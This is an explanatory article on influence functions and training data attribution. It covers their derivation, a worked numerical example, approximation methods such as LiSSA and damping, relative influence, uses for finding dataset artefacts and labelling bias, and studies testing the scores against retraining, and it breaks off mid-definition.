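# Influence functions: tracing neural network predictions to training data, and finding artefacts and bias

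## Tracing a prediction back to the training data

An influence function is a statistical tool that estimates how a trained model would change if one of its training examples were given slightly more or less weight, without retraining the model. In machine learning, researchers use it to trace a single output, such as the label on a photograph or a sentence from a chatbot, back to the training examples that most influenced it. They also use it for debugging. If a model relies on an accidental pattern in its training data, or treats one group of people worse than another, the examples behind that behaviour may show why.

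Influence functions are one family of training data attribution methods, which trace a model's behaviour to its training examples. They date from the statistics of the 1960s and 1970s but came into wide use with neural networks only after 2017.

### What would the model have said without this example?

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A second formula, the loss, measures how far the network's output for an example is from the right answer. Training searches for parameters that keep the average loss over all the training examples low, usually by gradient descent. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. The training program computes the gradient on a small batch of examples, changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with the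 next batch. By the end, each example has affected the parameters, but the parameters contain no record of which changes each example caused.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, asked how a prediction would differ if a given training example had been missing. The direct way to find out is leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting the example, training again and comparing the two models. Doing this for every image in a dataset of 60,000 takes 60,000 extra training runs. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in their survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, add that finding one example's exact effect on a multilayer network can be NP-complete in the worst case, so no efficient general method is known. Much training data now comes from the web, with labels from simple heuristics or untrained workers. *Revisiting Data Attribution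 for Influence Functions* (2025) gives the resulting outliers and wrong labels as a reason to trace predictions back to their sources.

An influence function replaces the retraining with a calculation on the finished model, using gradients and the curvature of the loss. The calculation starts from a query, which is the test input and output being traced, and gives every training example an influence score, its estimated effect on the query's loss. Papers differ on the sign of the score. Here, a positive score means that the example supports the output, and a negative score means that it opposes it. Removing a supporting example should make the model less confident in the output, while removing an opposing one should make it more confident.

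Whether a training example supports or opposes an answer depends on which output the query contains. *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions* (Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli, 2026) describes a small network that misread a handwritten 4 as a 2, and lists the ten training images with the most influence on its loss for the correct answer, "4". Six were 2s that resembled the misread digit and opposed the answer "4", while three were other 4s that supported it. If the query contained the mistaken answer "2" instead, we would expect roughly the reverse.

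Training usually starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models, and a change after deleting an example may be partly due to chance. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore study how the distribution of outputs over many runs shifts when the dataset changes. By this measure, an example can matter a good deal without changing the average output, because it makes the output more or less variable from run to run.

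### Marking words or retrieving examples

Most explanations of individual predictions take the model as given and look at the input. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this feature attribution: a method scores the parts of an input, such as pixels or words, by how much they mattered to the output. A saliency map, which colours the important regions of an image, is the familiar case. Instance attribution ranks training examples instead, and so has to reach back into the training process. (Zhang and colleagues also describe attribution to a model's internal components, which is a separate line of research.)

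*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the contrast with a made-up tweet, "yo! that's sick". A classifier has wrongly learned to associate African American Vernacular English and exclamation marks with toxic language, so it flags this harmless tweet. Feature attribution highlights tokens in the tweet, perhaps "yo" or "!", while instance attribution returns a training example labelled toxic, "shut up!".

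Neither answer is complete. The highlighting shows that "yo" counted against the tweet but doesn't explain why the classifier learned this. The retrieved example hints at the reason, but a reader still has to guess whether it was the rudeness, the brevity or the punctuation of "shut up!" that made it influential. Guessing is much harder when the training example is several paragraphs long. To address this, Pezeshkpour and colleagues combine the two methods and highlight the influential words inside the retrieved training examples, which in this case would pick out the exclamation mark.

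### What counts as an artefact

The exclamation mark is an artefact as Pezeshkpour and colleagues define the term. In their definition, an input x either has a feature f, so that f(x) = 1, or lacks it, so that f(x) = 0. The feature is an artefact if f(x) correlates with the label in the distribution that the training data came from, but not in the ideal distribution, which represents the task people want the model to learn. The correlation comes from how someone gathered or labelled the data. Exclamation marks correlated with toxicity in the collected tweets, but presumably would not in a fair sample of tweets with careful labels.

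Nobody can sample from the ideal distribution, so Pezeshkpour and colleagues suggest imagining well-trained annotators with all the relevant expertise, who label examples drawn carefully from the kind of material the model will be used on. The definition still leaves room for judgement about what the task is. For example, some film reviews in a widely used dataset contain a score such as "8/10", which classifiers use to decide whether the review is favourable. The score is a good clue to the reviewer's opinion, and it counts as an artefact only because the dataset is supposed to teach a model to read opinions from prose.

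An artefact in the data need not affect every model trained on it. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried a line of text naming the picture's source. One classifier, built on an older technique called Fisher vectors, relied on this tag. When the researchers cut the tag out, the classifier could no longer recognise the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, the answer changed from "car" to "horse". The other classifier, a deep neural network, relied on the horse and rider, and removing the tag left its decision almost unchanged. Both had excellent accuracy on the benchmark, so the usual test did not reveal the problem. The researchers found it with feature attribution,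 using heatmaps of the pixels that mattered to each decision. This worked because the tag was visible in the pictures they examined.

### Three things called bias

The horse classifier was badly wrong about horses, but it didn't treat anyone unfairly. People still often call such a model biased, and they use the same word for at least three other problems that need different remedies.

Labelling bias occurs when label errors affect one group or class more than others. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) models it by flipping each record's label with a probability that depends on the person's group and true label, leaving the rest of the record unchanged. Its real example is a US health-care algorithm that used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for the patient's needs. Hospitals and insurers had historically spent less on Black patients than on white patients with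 the same needs, so the labels understated how ill Black patients were. As a result, Black patients were on average sicker than white patients with the same risk score.

In selection bias, the labels may all be correct, but the sample misrepresents some group. In Favier and colleagues' model, the coin now decides whether a record enters the dataset. They point to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration used a system to choose parents for fraud audits and falsely accused thousands of them. The underlying data relied heavily on tips from the public. If people reported foreign nationals more readily than Dutch citizens who had done the same thing, fraud by foreigners was over-represented in the data. Favier and colleagues consider this plausible but do not claim to have shown it.

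Group unfairness is a difference between groups of people in a model's error rates or in how often it makes favourable decisions. It is a property of the model's outputs rather than its data. One common measure, the demographic parity difference, is the gap between two groups in the probability of a favourable decision. Another is the gap in false positive or false negative rates. A model can have a small gap on one measure and a large gap on another.

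Labelling bias and selection bias can each cause unfairness, sometimes by creating an artefact. In the tweet example, the dialect is an artefact because it correlates with the label "toxic" in the collected data, and the classifier then penalises people who write in that dialect.

A model can also be unfair when its training data contain no artefacts. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits the gap in error between two groups into three parts. The first is noise, the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the recorded variables. The second is variance, the error that comes from learning from a limited sample. The third is misfit, where the type of model suits one group better than the other. Statisticians also call this "bias", in a different sense from unfairness. Suppose a hospital's records predict death in intensive care less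 well for one ethnic group, because nobody measured something that matters more in that group. Even if every label is right and every correlation is genuine, the best possible predictor will make more mistakes about those patients. In the paper's experiments, the accuracy of mortality predictions for cancer patients varied by as much as 20% between groups. Deleting suspicious training examples would not reduce a gap that comes from noise. Chen and colleagues recommend measuring more variables, or collecting more examples where the gap comes from small samples.

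The case for tracing individual examples is stronger for labelling bias. Standard fairness methods adjust a model until some measure is equal across groups, on the assumption that the labels are correct. Jørgensen and colleagues, citing earlier theoretical work, point out that this can make matters worse for most groups when the labels are wrong. Favier and colleagues add that rebalancing the numbers is not enough in the health-care case, because the corrections have to reach the right patients. A ranking of training examples could in principle identify those patients. Selection bias is harder to trace, because a person who never entered the dataset has no influence score. At best, the examples that did get in will look odd, as they did in a test on hospital readmissions that Koh and Liang devised.

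### From robust statistics to neural networks

Frank Hampel introduced the influence function to robust statistics, the study of estimates that hold up when some of the data are bad. Hans Künsch, in the Institute of Mathematical Statistics' *Obituary* (2018), described it as the approximate effect on an estimate of inserting, deleting or modifying a single observation. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated it as essentially a first derivative of the estimator. The worry behind this work is that one bad observation can distort an estimate. Hammoudeh and Lowd give the example of a line fitted by least squares to points along y = 2x and one stray at x = 5, y = 1.2. The stray pulls the line so far that it predicts all the training points poorly.

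Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, measured how far the fitted coefficients move when one observation is removed, and proved that this can be calculated from the full fit without rerunning the regression for each point. The measure, now called Cook's distance, combines how badly the fit misses a point with how much pull the point has on the fit. The point with the worst fit is not always the most influential. In US employment figures for 1947 to 1962, the year with the largest studentized residual (the miss divided by its standard error) was 1956, but its distance was only 0.23. The most influential year was 1951, at 0.61, which Cook noted was the first full year of the Korean War. Cook and Weisberg (1980), in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, extended the approach to groups of cases,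 using data from cloud-seeding experiments in Florida. Koh and Liang give 24 observations and 10 parameters as typical of the period, whereas neural networks have millions of parameters. The classical theory also assumes that the loss has a single minimum, which is generally not true of neural networks. In 2017, Koh and Liang introduced a way to approximate influence scores at that scale and gave evidence that the scores could remain informative when the assumptions failed.

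In one demonstration, Koh and Liang compared two classifiers that tell dogs from fish, each trained on 900 photographs of each animal. The first was Inception v3, then a leading image network, with every layer fixed except the last. The second was a support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel, an older method that in this case compared images pixel by pixel. They chose a picture of a fish that both classifiers identified correctly and computed the influence of all 1,800 training images on each classifier's prediction.

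For the support vector machine, a training image's influence faded with its distance from the test picture in raw pixels. Nearby fish mostly supported the answer, nearby dogs mostly opposed it, and distant images had almost no effect, so the classifier was in effect a nearest-neighbour lookup. Inception's influence scores were much less related to pixel distance. Its two most supportive images suggested to Koh and Liang that it had learned the distinctive look of a clownfish, whereas the support vector machine's top two matched the test picture only superficially.

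Some of the training images that most supported Inception's "fish" prediction were of dogs. A classifier learns a boundary between two classes, and training examples from both classes affect where it lies. The helpful dog images were very different from the test fish in the network's internal representation, so learning to label them as dogs also moved the fish further onto its own side of the boundary. A search for similar training images would not have found them.

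The comparison uses only one test picture, and the remark about clownfish is Koh and Liang's interpretation of two images. They did not remove the dog images from the training data and retrain the network to see whether its predicted probability of fish fell.

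## How an influence score is derived and computed

The influence scores of the dog photographs that supported the answer "fish" were calculated from three quantities: the gradient of the loss on the training example, the gradient of the loss on the query, and the curvature of the loss around the trained parameters. Because deleting an example is all or nothing and calculus is better suited to gradual changes, the derivation changes the example's weight by a tiny amount, calculates how the trained parameters respond, and extrapolates that response to a full deletion.

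### From a change of weight to a change of loss

Write L(z, θ) for the loss on an example z when the parameters are θ, and R(θ) for the average loss over the n training examples. Suppose training has found the parameters θ\* that minimise R. Now give one training example z some extra weight ε, so that training would instead minimise

R(θ) + ε L(z, θ).

The new minimum, θ(ε), equals the old minimum θ\* at ε = 0. Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so setting ε = −1/n removes z.

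The gradient is zero at a minimum, so the new parameters satisfy

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

For a small ε the parameters move only a little, and a first-order expansion is enough: the gradient at the new point is roughly the gradient at the old point plus its rate of change times the distance moved. That rate of change is the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which describes how the training loss curves around θ\*. Dropping products of two small quantities leaves

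∇R(θ\*) + H (θ(ε) − θ\*) + ε ∇L(z, θ\*) ≈ 0.

The first term is zero because θ\* minimises R. Solving for the movement gives

θ(ε) − θ\* ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ\*).

A training example's gradient sets the direction of the push on the parameters, and the inverse Hessian determines how far they move in response. The parameters barely move in directions where the loss curves steeply, because the loss on the other examples would rise fast, but they move a long way in directions where it is nearly flat.

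The chain rule then carries the movement over to the query q. Setting ε = −1/n and multiplying by the gradient of the query's loss gives the predicted change in that loss when z is removed:

(1/n) ∇L(q, θ\*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ\*).

This is the influence score. Many papers omit the factor 1/n, which is the same for every training example and doesn't affect the ranking.

With this formula, supporting examples have positive scores, because removing them raises the query's loss. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sign, as do Hammoudeh and Lowd. Koh and Liang define influence as the effect of adding weight to a training example, which puts a minus sign in front of the formula. *FastIF* (2020) uses their sign and describes the training examples with the most positive scores as harmful.

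One of the derivation's three assumptions is that training has reached a minimum, where ∇R(θ\*) is zero, but people often stop training a neural network before that point. Koh and Liang show that, close to a minimum, the remaining gradient adds roughly the same shift whichever example is reweighted, so examples can still be compared.

The Hessian exists only if the loss is twice differentiable. The hinge loss of a support vector machine has a kink, as do the ReLU units in many neural networks. When Koh and Liang ignored the kink in the hinge loss, their scores greatly overstated the effect of removing examples. They fixed the problem by replacing the hinge with a close, smooth approximation.

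The Hessian must also be positive definite, meaning the loss curves upward in every direction from θ\*. Otherwise H may have no inverse, or θ\* may not be a minimum. Neural networks usually break this assumption too, since their loss can be flat in some directions and curve downward in others. Measuring how much this matters in practice requires retraining the model.

### A worked example

Suppose a model's only parameter is θ, the number it predicts for every input, and its loss on an example z is ½(θ − z)². The average loss is lowest when θ is the mean of the training data, so training on 1, 2, 3 and 10 gives θ = 4.

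The gradient of the loss on an example z is θ − z, and the second derivative is 1 everywhere, so H = 1. For the example 10, the gradient is 4 − 10 = −6, so the formula predicts that removing it will change the parameter by −6/4 = −1.5. The actual change is −2, because the mean of the remaining examples, 1, 2 and 3, is 2.

Now let the query have the value 1. Its loss is ½(4 − 1)² = 4.5 and its gradient is 3. The predicted change in loss is 3 × −1.5 = −4.5, while the true loss falls from 4.5 to 0.5, a change of −4.0. The score is negative, so the 10 opposes this query. The same calculation for each of the four examples gives:

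| Example removed | Predicted change in the query's loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.25 | +3.50 |
| 2 | +1.50 | +2.22 |
| 3 | +0.75 | +1.06 |
| 10 | −4.50 | −4.00 |

The predictions are all inaccurate, but their order is correct. They also add up to zero, as they do for any model at an exact minimum, because the training gradients cancel there. So every query has both supporting and opposing examples, unless all its scores are zero.

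The prediction for the 10 contains two errors that partly cancel. First, the predicted movement of −1.5 is too short. If the parameter moved only that far, the query's loss would fall by only 3.375. Second, the chain rule treats the query's loss as a straight line when it is a curve, which overstates the fall. With the correct movement of −2, the straight line would give a fall of 6.

The predicted movement is too short because the formula uses the curvature of the full dataset. Each of the four examples contributes one unit of curvature, so removing the 10 leaves three units, but the formula still divides the gradient by four. Dividing −6 by three gives exactly −2. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) analyses this correction, a single Newton step, which uses the Hessian of the remaining examples. It is exact whenever the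 loss is quadratic, but it needs a new inverse Hessian for every set of removed examples, whereas an influence function can reuse one inverse for all of them.

Koh and Liang also derive a formula for changing an example instead of deleting it, which suits questions about wrong labels. It uses the new example's gradient minus the old one's. If the 10 was a typing error for 2, the gradient changes from −6 to 2, and the predicted movement is −(2 + 6)/4 = −2. This prediction is exact because the dataset still has four examples and the curvature hasn't changed.

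The errors in predicting the effect of a deletion shrink quickly as the dataset grows. If 39 points average 2 and a fortieth point is 10, the mean is 2.2 and the gradient for the 10 is −7.8. The predicted movement of the mean when the 10 is removed is −7.8/40 = −0.195, and the true movement is −0.2. For the query at 1, the predicted change in loss is −0.234 and the true change is −0.22. The 10 now contributes a fortieth of the curvature instead of a quarter, so ignoring the curvature lost with its removal adds little error. The error from the straight-line approximation shrinks even faster. It equals half the square of the true movement, so it falls from 2 in the small dataset to 0.02 in the larger one.

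The same idea extends to models with many parameters. In *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025), Rubinstein and Hopkins divide the predicted movement by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage, roughly its share of the curvature along the direction in which it moves the parameters. This works directly for logistic regression and similar models. In the worked example, the leverage is 1/4 for the small dataset and 1/40 for the larger one, so the division changes −1.5 to −2 and −0.195 to −0.2.

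Without regularisation, the leverages of all the examples in such a model add up to the number of parameters. The average leverage is therefore the number of parameters divided by the number of examples, and uncorrected scores should become less accurate as this ratio approaches one. Rubinstein and Hopkins saw this with a classifier of film reviews that had 512 features. The ordinary and rescaled estimates agreed when reviews far outnumbered features, but the ordinary ones became too low as the number of reviews fell. For logistic regression on idealised Gaussian data, their analysis of the Newton step implies that the average error in the parameters from removing one example is roughly proportional to p^1.5/n², where p is the number of parameters and n is the number of examples. The proof requires p to be far smaller than n, so it doesn't cover most neural networks.

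### How influence differs from similarity

Someone looking for the training examples behind a prediction might simply search for those that resemble the query. Logistic regression makes it easy to see what influence adds. Each example has a list of features x and a label y, which is +1 or −1. If p is the probability that the model gives to the training example's label, and p_q the probability that it gives to the query's, then the score, without the factor 1/n, is

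y_q y × (1 − p_q) × (1 − p) × x_qᵀ H⁻¹ x.

A similarity search on the features would use only x_qᵀ x, with the product of the labels supplying a sign. The factor 1 − p_q is the same for every training example, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

The factor 1 − p gives more weight to examples with a high loss. An example whose label the model predicts with 99% confidence has a factor of 0.01. A mislabelled example to whose recorded label the model assigns a probability of only 10% has a factor of 0.9, so its influence is 90 times as large if everything else is equal. Well-fitted examples have little influence because their loss gradients are small.

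The inverse Hessian gives more weight to directions that little other data constrains. In a spam filter with one parameter per word, if thousands of training emails contain "free", deleting one of them hardly changes that word's parameter. If only two contain "sesterces", deleting either can change that word's parameter a lot, so both will have a large influence on any query containing the word.

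Koh and Liang tested these factors on a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s, using a test image of a 7. Without the training-loss factor, many examples that should have scored near zero appeared highly influential. Without the inverse Hessian, every 7 appeared to support the answer and every 1 to oppose it. This was inevitable because pixel values are never negative, so the product x_qᵀ x can't be either. With the full formula, many of the 7s opposed the answer. One that they display looks quite unlike the test image, and training on it makes the model less confident that the test image is a 7.

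The dog photographs can support the answer "fish" for a similar reason. Training only the last layer of the Inception network amounts to logistic regression on the features from the layer below. Dog and fish photographs have opposite labels, so the product of their labels is negative. If x_qᵀ H⁻¹ x is also negative, the score is positive, which indicates support.

### Computing the score without the inverse

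For a model with p parameters and n training examples, the Hessian has p² entries. Computing it takes on the order of np² operations, and inverting it takes on the order of p³. This is manageable for Koh and Liang's classifier of handwritten digits, which has 7,840 parameters and 55,000 training images. A language model with seven billion parameters would have a Hessian with about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store.

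The score needs only a product involving the inverse, however. Because H is symmetric, a program can first compute the vector

s = H⁻¹ ∇L(q, θ\*)

for the query, and then multiply s by the gradient of each training example in turn. The hard part has to be done once per query instead of once per training example.

Finding s means solving Hs = g, where g is the query's gradient. Iterative methods can do this without building H, using only Hessian-vector products, which multiply H by a chosen vector v. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction v. One can estimate it by comparing the gradients at two nearby points, or compute it exactly with Barak Pearlmutter's algorithm, which takes about as long as computing a gradient.

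Conjugate gradients, the classical method, solves the equation by finding the lowest point of the bowl-shaped function ½ tᵀHt − gᵀt, which is at t = s. Each step moves in a direction chosen to preserve the progress of earlier steps. In exact arithmetic it finishes within p steps, and a good approximation often takes far fewer. But every step needs a pass through all n training examples. Sampling a few examples per step would take less computation, but Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) note in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that conjugate gradients tends to perform poorly with the resulting noise.

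For large datasets, Koh and Liang turned to LiSSA, the Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm. Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan (2016), in *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time*, had designed it for training convex models such as logistic regression. It is easiest to follow with a single number. If a lies between 0 and 2, then

1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + (1 − a)³ + …

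For a = 0.5, the running total goes 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on towards 2. Each total is 1 plus (1 − a) times the one before, so the calculation never divides by a. The version for matrices starts with the estimate s₀ = g and repeats

sⱼ = g + (I − H) sⱼ₋₁,

where I is the identity matrix. At each step the program can replace H with the Hessian of a single random training example, or of a small batch, because the errors average out. If the curvature is too large the series diverges, so in practice the program multiplies the Hessian by a small step size first.

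On the handwritten digits, Koh and Liang ran 5,000 steps, each with one training image, and averaged ten repeats, for a total of 50,000 sampled images, fewer than the dataset contains. A single run was noisier but was still enough to identify the most influential images. Scoring all the training images for one query takes on the order of np + rtp operations, where n is the number of training images, p the number of parameters, r the number of repeats and t the number of steps. For this classifier that is about 800 million operations. Building and inverting the Hessian directly takes nearly four trillion, but only has to be done once for all queries.

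Flat directions slow LiSSA down. For a = 0.01, the series should reach 100, but after 100 terms it has reached only 63, and it needs about 500 to get past 99. A large network has many such directions, and *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* reports that accurate results often take thousands of steps. Wang and colleagues found that these directions are essential for good influence scores, so stopping early makes the scores much worse. Their method adjusts the steps with EK-FAC, an approximation of the Hessian that takes less compute, and needs only hundreds of steps.

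Users also have to choose the step size, batch size and number of steps, with no clear way to check the result. Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, show that LiSSA is equivalent to stochastic gradient descent on the same quadratic function that conjugate gradients minimises. They derive settings from two measurable properties of the curvature matrix, its largest eigenvalue and its trace. If the batches are too small, the method may not converge, even with a suitable step size. They suggest at least 150 steps for ResNet-18, an image network with 11 million parameters, and at least 1,000 for Llama-1 and 2,000 for Mistral, language models with seven billion parameters each. They could run the calculation for models of that size on one machine with four A100 GPUs.

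Even so, Hammoudeh and Lowd cite run times of several hours for a single query on deep models. Someone with many queries might do better to retrain the model repeatedly and reuse the retrained versions for all of them. Once s is known, the program still has to compute the gradient of every training example being scored, which can mean a full pass through the training data. Those gradients don't depend on the query, so *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) proposes storing them in compressed form for reuse.

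### What damping changes

All these methods fail if the Hessian has no inverse. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant λ to each entry on the Hessian's diagonal. With λ = 0.01, the inverse in a direction where the curvature is 10 changes only from 0.1 to 0.0999, but where the curvature is 0.0001, it drops from 10,000 to 99. Damping therefore sharply reduces the influence of examples that act mainly along nearly flat directions, while barely changing the influence of those that act along steep ones.

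Adding λ to the diagonal also changes what the score estimates. It is equivalent to penalising the parameters for moving away from their trained values, so a damped score estimates the effect of removing an example while the parameters stay close to those values, a restriction that leave-one-out retraining does not have.

A small amount of damping can't make the curvature positive in a direction where the loss curves steeply downward. If the curvature is −0.5, adding 0.01 leaves it negative. Klochkov and Liu point out that neural networks have directions of downward curvature, and that it isn't always slight. Most recent work therefore replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix. The Hessian is the sum of two parts. The first comes from how the loss curves as the network's outputs change, and for the usual losses this curvature is never negative. The second comes from the second derivatives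 of the network itself and can have either sign. The Gauss-Newton matrix keeps only the first part, so adding any positive damping makes it invertible. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes using the Gauss-Newton matrix with damping as standard practice.

There is no standard amount of damping. Koh and Liang used 0.01 for a small image network, and Klochkov and Liu used 5 to illustrate their settings for much larger models. Part of the difference may come from the scale of the curvature in each model. Hammoudeh and Lowd warn that the damping constant is hard to tune, since there may be no correct answer to compare against, and that LiSSA can diverge if the constant is too small.

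### Keeping outliers from topping every list

Examples with a high loss have large gradients, so a few outliers and mislabelled examples can dominate the rankings for many unrelated queries. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, used a logistic regression model of handwritten digits and found the most supportive training image for each of 10,000 test images. The results included only 2,704 different training images, and on average the model gave their labels a probability of 0.17. Such images do affect the model, but they do little to explain why it gave a particular answer.

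RelatIF, short for relative influence, divides an example's score by the size of its effect on the model as a whole. One version divides by the length of the parameter movement, ‖H⁻¹∇L(z, θ\*)‖. Another divides by the square root of the example's influence on its own loss, which tracks how much the model's predictions change overall. Barshan and colleagues derive both versions by looking for the example whose reweighting can most change the query's loss while changing the model by no more than a small fixed amount.

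Suppose a model has two parameters and the query's gradient is (1, 0), so only movement in the first parameter affects the query's loss. Removing an outlier would move the parameters by (3, 10), and removing an ordinary example would move them by (2, 0.5). The outlier has the higher influence, 3 against 2. Relative influence divides each score by the length of the movement, which gives 0.29 for the outlier and 0.97 for the ordinary example. The ordinary example now ranks higher because nearly all of its movement is in the first parameter. Relative influence depends on the angle between the movement and the query's gradient and does not depend on the movement's length.

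With relative influence, the number of different top images for the 10,000 digits rose from 2,704 to between 8,500 and 8,800, depending on the version, and the average probability of their labels rose to about 0.93. Barshan and colleagues then removed the top image for each of 100 test images and retrained. Removing the images chosen by ordinary influence raised the test image's loss by 0.0106 on average and moved the parameters by 0.039. Removing those chosen by the parameter version of relative influence raised the loss by 0.0084, about four-fifths as much, and moved the parameters by 0.004, about a tenth as much.

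Their classifier of surnames by language shows the difference. For the name "Vasyukov", which the classifier labelled Russian, ordinary influence returned Russian names that the classifier had mistaken for Japanese, including "Tokovoi" and "Bakai". Relative influence returned "Gasyukov", "Tzarakov" and other Russian names ending in "kov". Most people would find the second list a better explanation, though Barshan and colleagues didn't test this on users. The first list may be more useful for cleaning a dataset, since relative influence can rank a damaging, mislabelled example lower because it affects so much else. Barshan and colleagues suggest a data scientist might want to see both.

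Relative influence takes more computation because the divisor depends on the training example, so solving for one vector s per query is no longer enough. Barshan and colleagues precomputed the divisors with a simplified Hessian based on K-FAC, which handles each layer separately. The idea is still used for language models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) divides by the size of the training gradient, after an EK-FAC correction, so that sentences with large gradients don't dominate. Sindlinger and colleagues adjust the gradients of the query and the training example for curvature, then scale each to unit length. For any one query and a given curvature matrix, this gives the same ranking as dividing by the square root of the training example's influence on itself.

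## Do the scores match what retraining does?

The most direct way to check an influence score is to compare it with the result of leave-one-out retraining. Koh and Liang did this for a logistic regression model with 7,840 parameters, trained to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They took a test image that the model had misclassified, found the 500 training images with the largest scores, positive or negative, and retrained without each of them in turn. The predicted and actual changes matched closely, both with conjugate gradients and with the noisier LiSSA method. This model satisfies all the assumptions behind the formula.

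Koh and Liang also tested two models that don't meet the assumptions behind influence functions. For a support vector machine with a smoothed hinge loss, the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.95 over the 100 most influential images (a value of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line). The second model was a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of MNIST. It had not converged after 500,000 steps, and its Hessian was not positive definite, so they used damping. The correlation for its 100 most influential images was 0.86. This was a weaker form of retraining, however, because they continued from the trained network for 30,000 steps without the deleted image instead of starting again from random parameters.

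### Larger networks, lower correlations

A network of 2,616 parameters is tiny. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) repeated the check on a range of networks, again continuing training from the trained parameters. It mostly reported Spearman correlations, which compare only the order of the predicted and actual changes.

The first tests used Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, because a network for it is small enough that its exact Hessian can be computed. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the correlation was 0.97 after training with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers lowered it too. Replacing the exact Hessian with a stochastic approximation made only a slight difference, so most of the error came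 from elsewhere.

The next table gives their Spearman correlations for larger networks, all trained with weight decay. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. In each case the query was the test image with the highest loss, and the comparison covered its 40 most influential training images.

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | not tested |
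| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

The correlation also depended on the choice of query and training images. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, it fell to 0.09 for a query with a middling loss. Even in the small convolutional network, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across queries, and it dropped considerably for training images with low scores. Weight decay did not always help, since ResNet-18 had a higher correlation on CIFAR-10 without it (0.69).

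On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training photographs, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15. Basu and colleagues doubted that retraining was a reliable test in this case. When they trained the network for two more epochs (passes through the data) without deleting anything, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679. A change that large can easily hide the effect of deleting one photograph in 1.2 million, so the low correlations are weak evidence about the scores' accuracy.

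In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues questioned the rest of the test design. They ran the Iris experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of width or depth on the correlation. The original paper had reported no statistical tests. They also showed two cases with a Spearman correlation of about 0.85, but the estimates followed the true changes in only one and were far off in the other. When they continued training an MNIST network with one image removed, the test loss fluctuated, which suggests that the network was leaving its original minimum instead of adjusting to the missing image.

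Even so, only their small fully connected network on MNIST had a significant correlation. The larger networks, LeNet and VGG13, did not. Epifano and colleagues argue that, because the tests are flawed, there is no evidence that the scores are inaccurate, but flawed tests can't show that the scores are accurate either.

### The question a damped score answers

Influence scores could disagree with retraining because they are calculated inaccurately or because retraining measures something else. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) separated these possibilities by moving from retraining to the influence score in five steps and measuring how much the network's outputs changed at each step.

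The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from the original random parameters and continuing from the trained ones. A network with more parameters than examples has many minima, and the starting point affects which one it reaches, but influence functions describe only the neighbourhood of the trained parameters. The proximity gap comes from damping, which keeps the parameters near their trained values. The non-convergence gap arises when training stopped early, because retraining then also completes the unfinished training.

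The remaining two are errors in the calculation itself. Linearisation error comes from treating a curved response as a straight line, and solver error comes from approximating the inverse Hessian product. In most of the neural networks, both errors were at least ten times smaller than the three gaps. In logistic regression, all five were small.

The one-parameter model from the previous section, with 39 points that average 2 and a fortieth at 10, illustrates the non-convergence gap. The minimum is at 2.2, but suppose training stopped at 3. If we delete the 10 and train to the end, the parameter moves to 2, a change of −1. Of this, −0.8 would have happened anyway with more training, and only −0.2 is due to the deletion. The influence formula uses the gradient of the deleted point's loss at 3, which is 3 − 10 = −7, and predicts a change of −7/40 = −0.175. This is close to the −0.2 due to the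 deletion, though much smaller than the total change of −1 after retraining.

Bae and colleagues defined a target that leaves out the three gaps, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let θˢ be the parameters at the point where training stopped, and f(θ, xᵢ) the network's output for training input xᵢ. The PBRF for removing z is the θ that minimises

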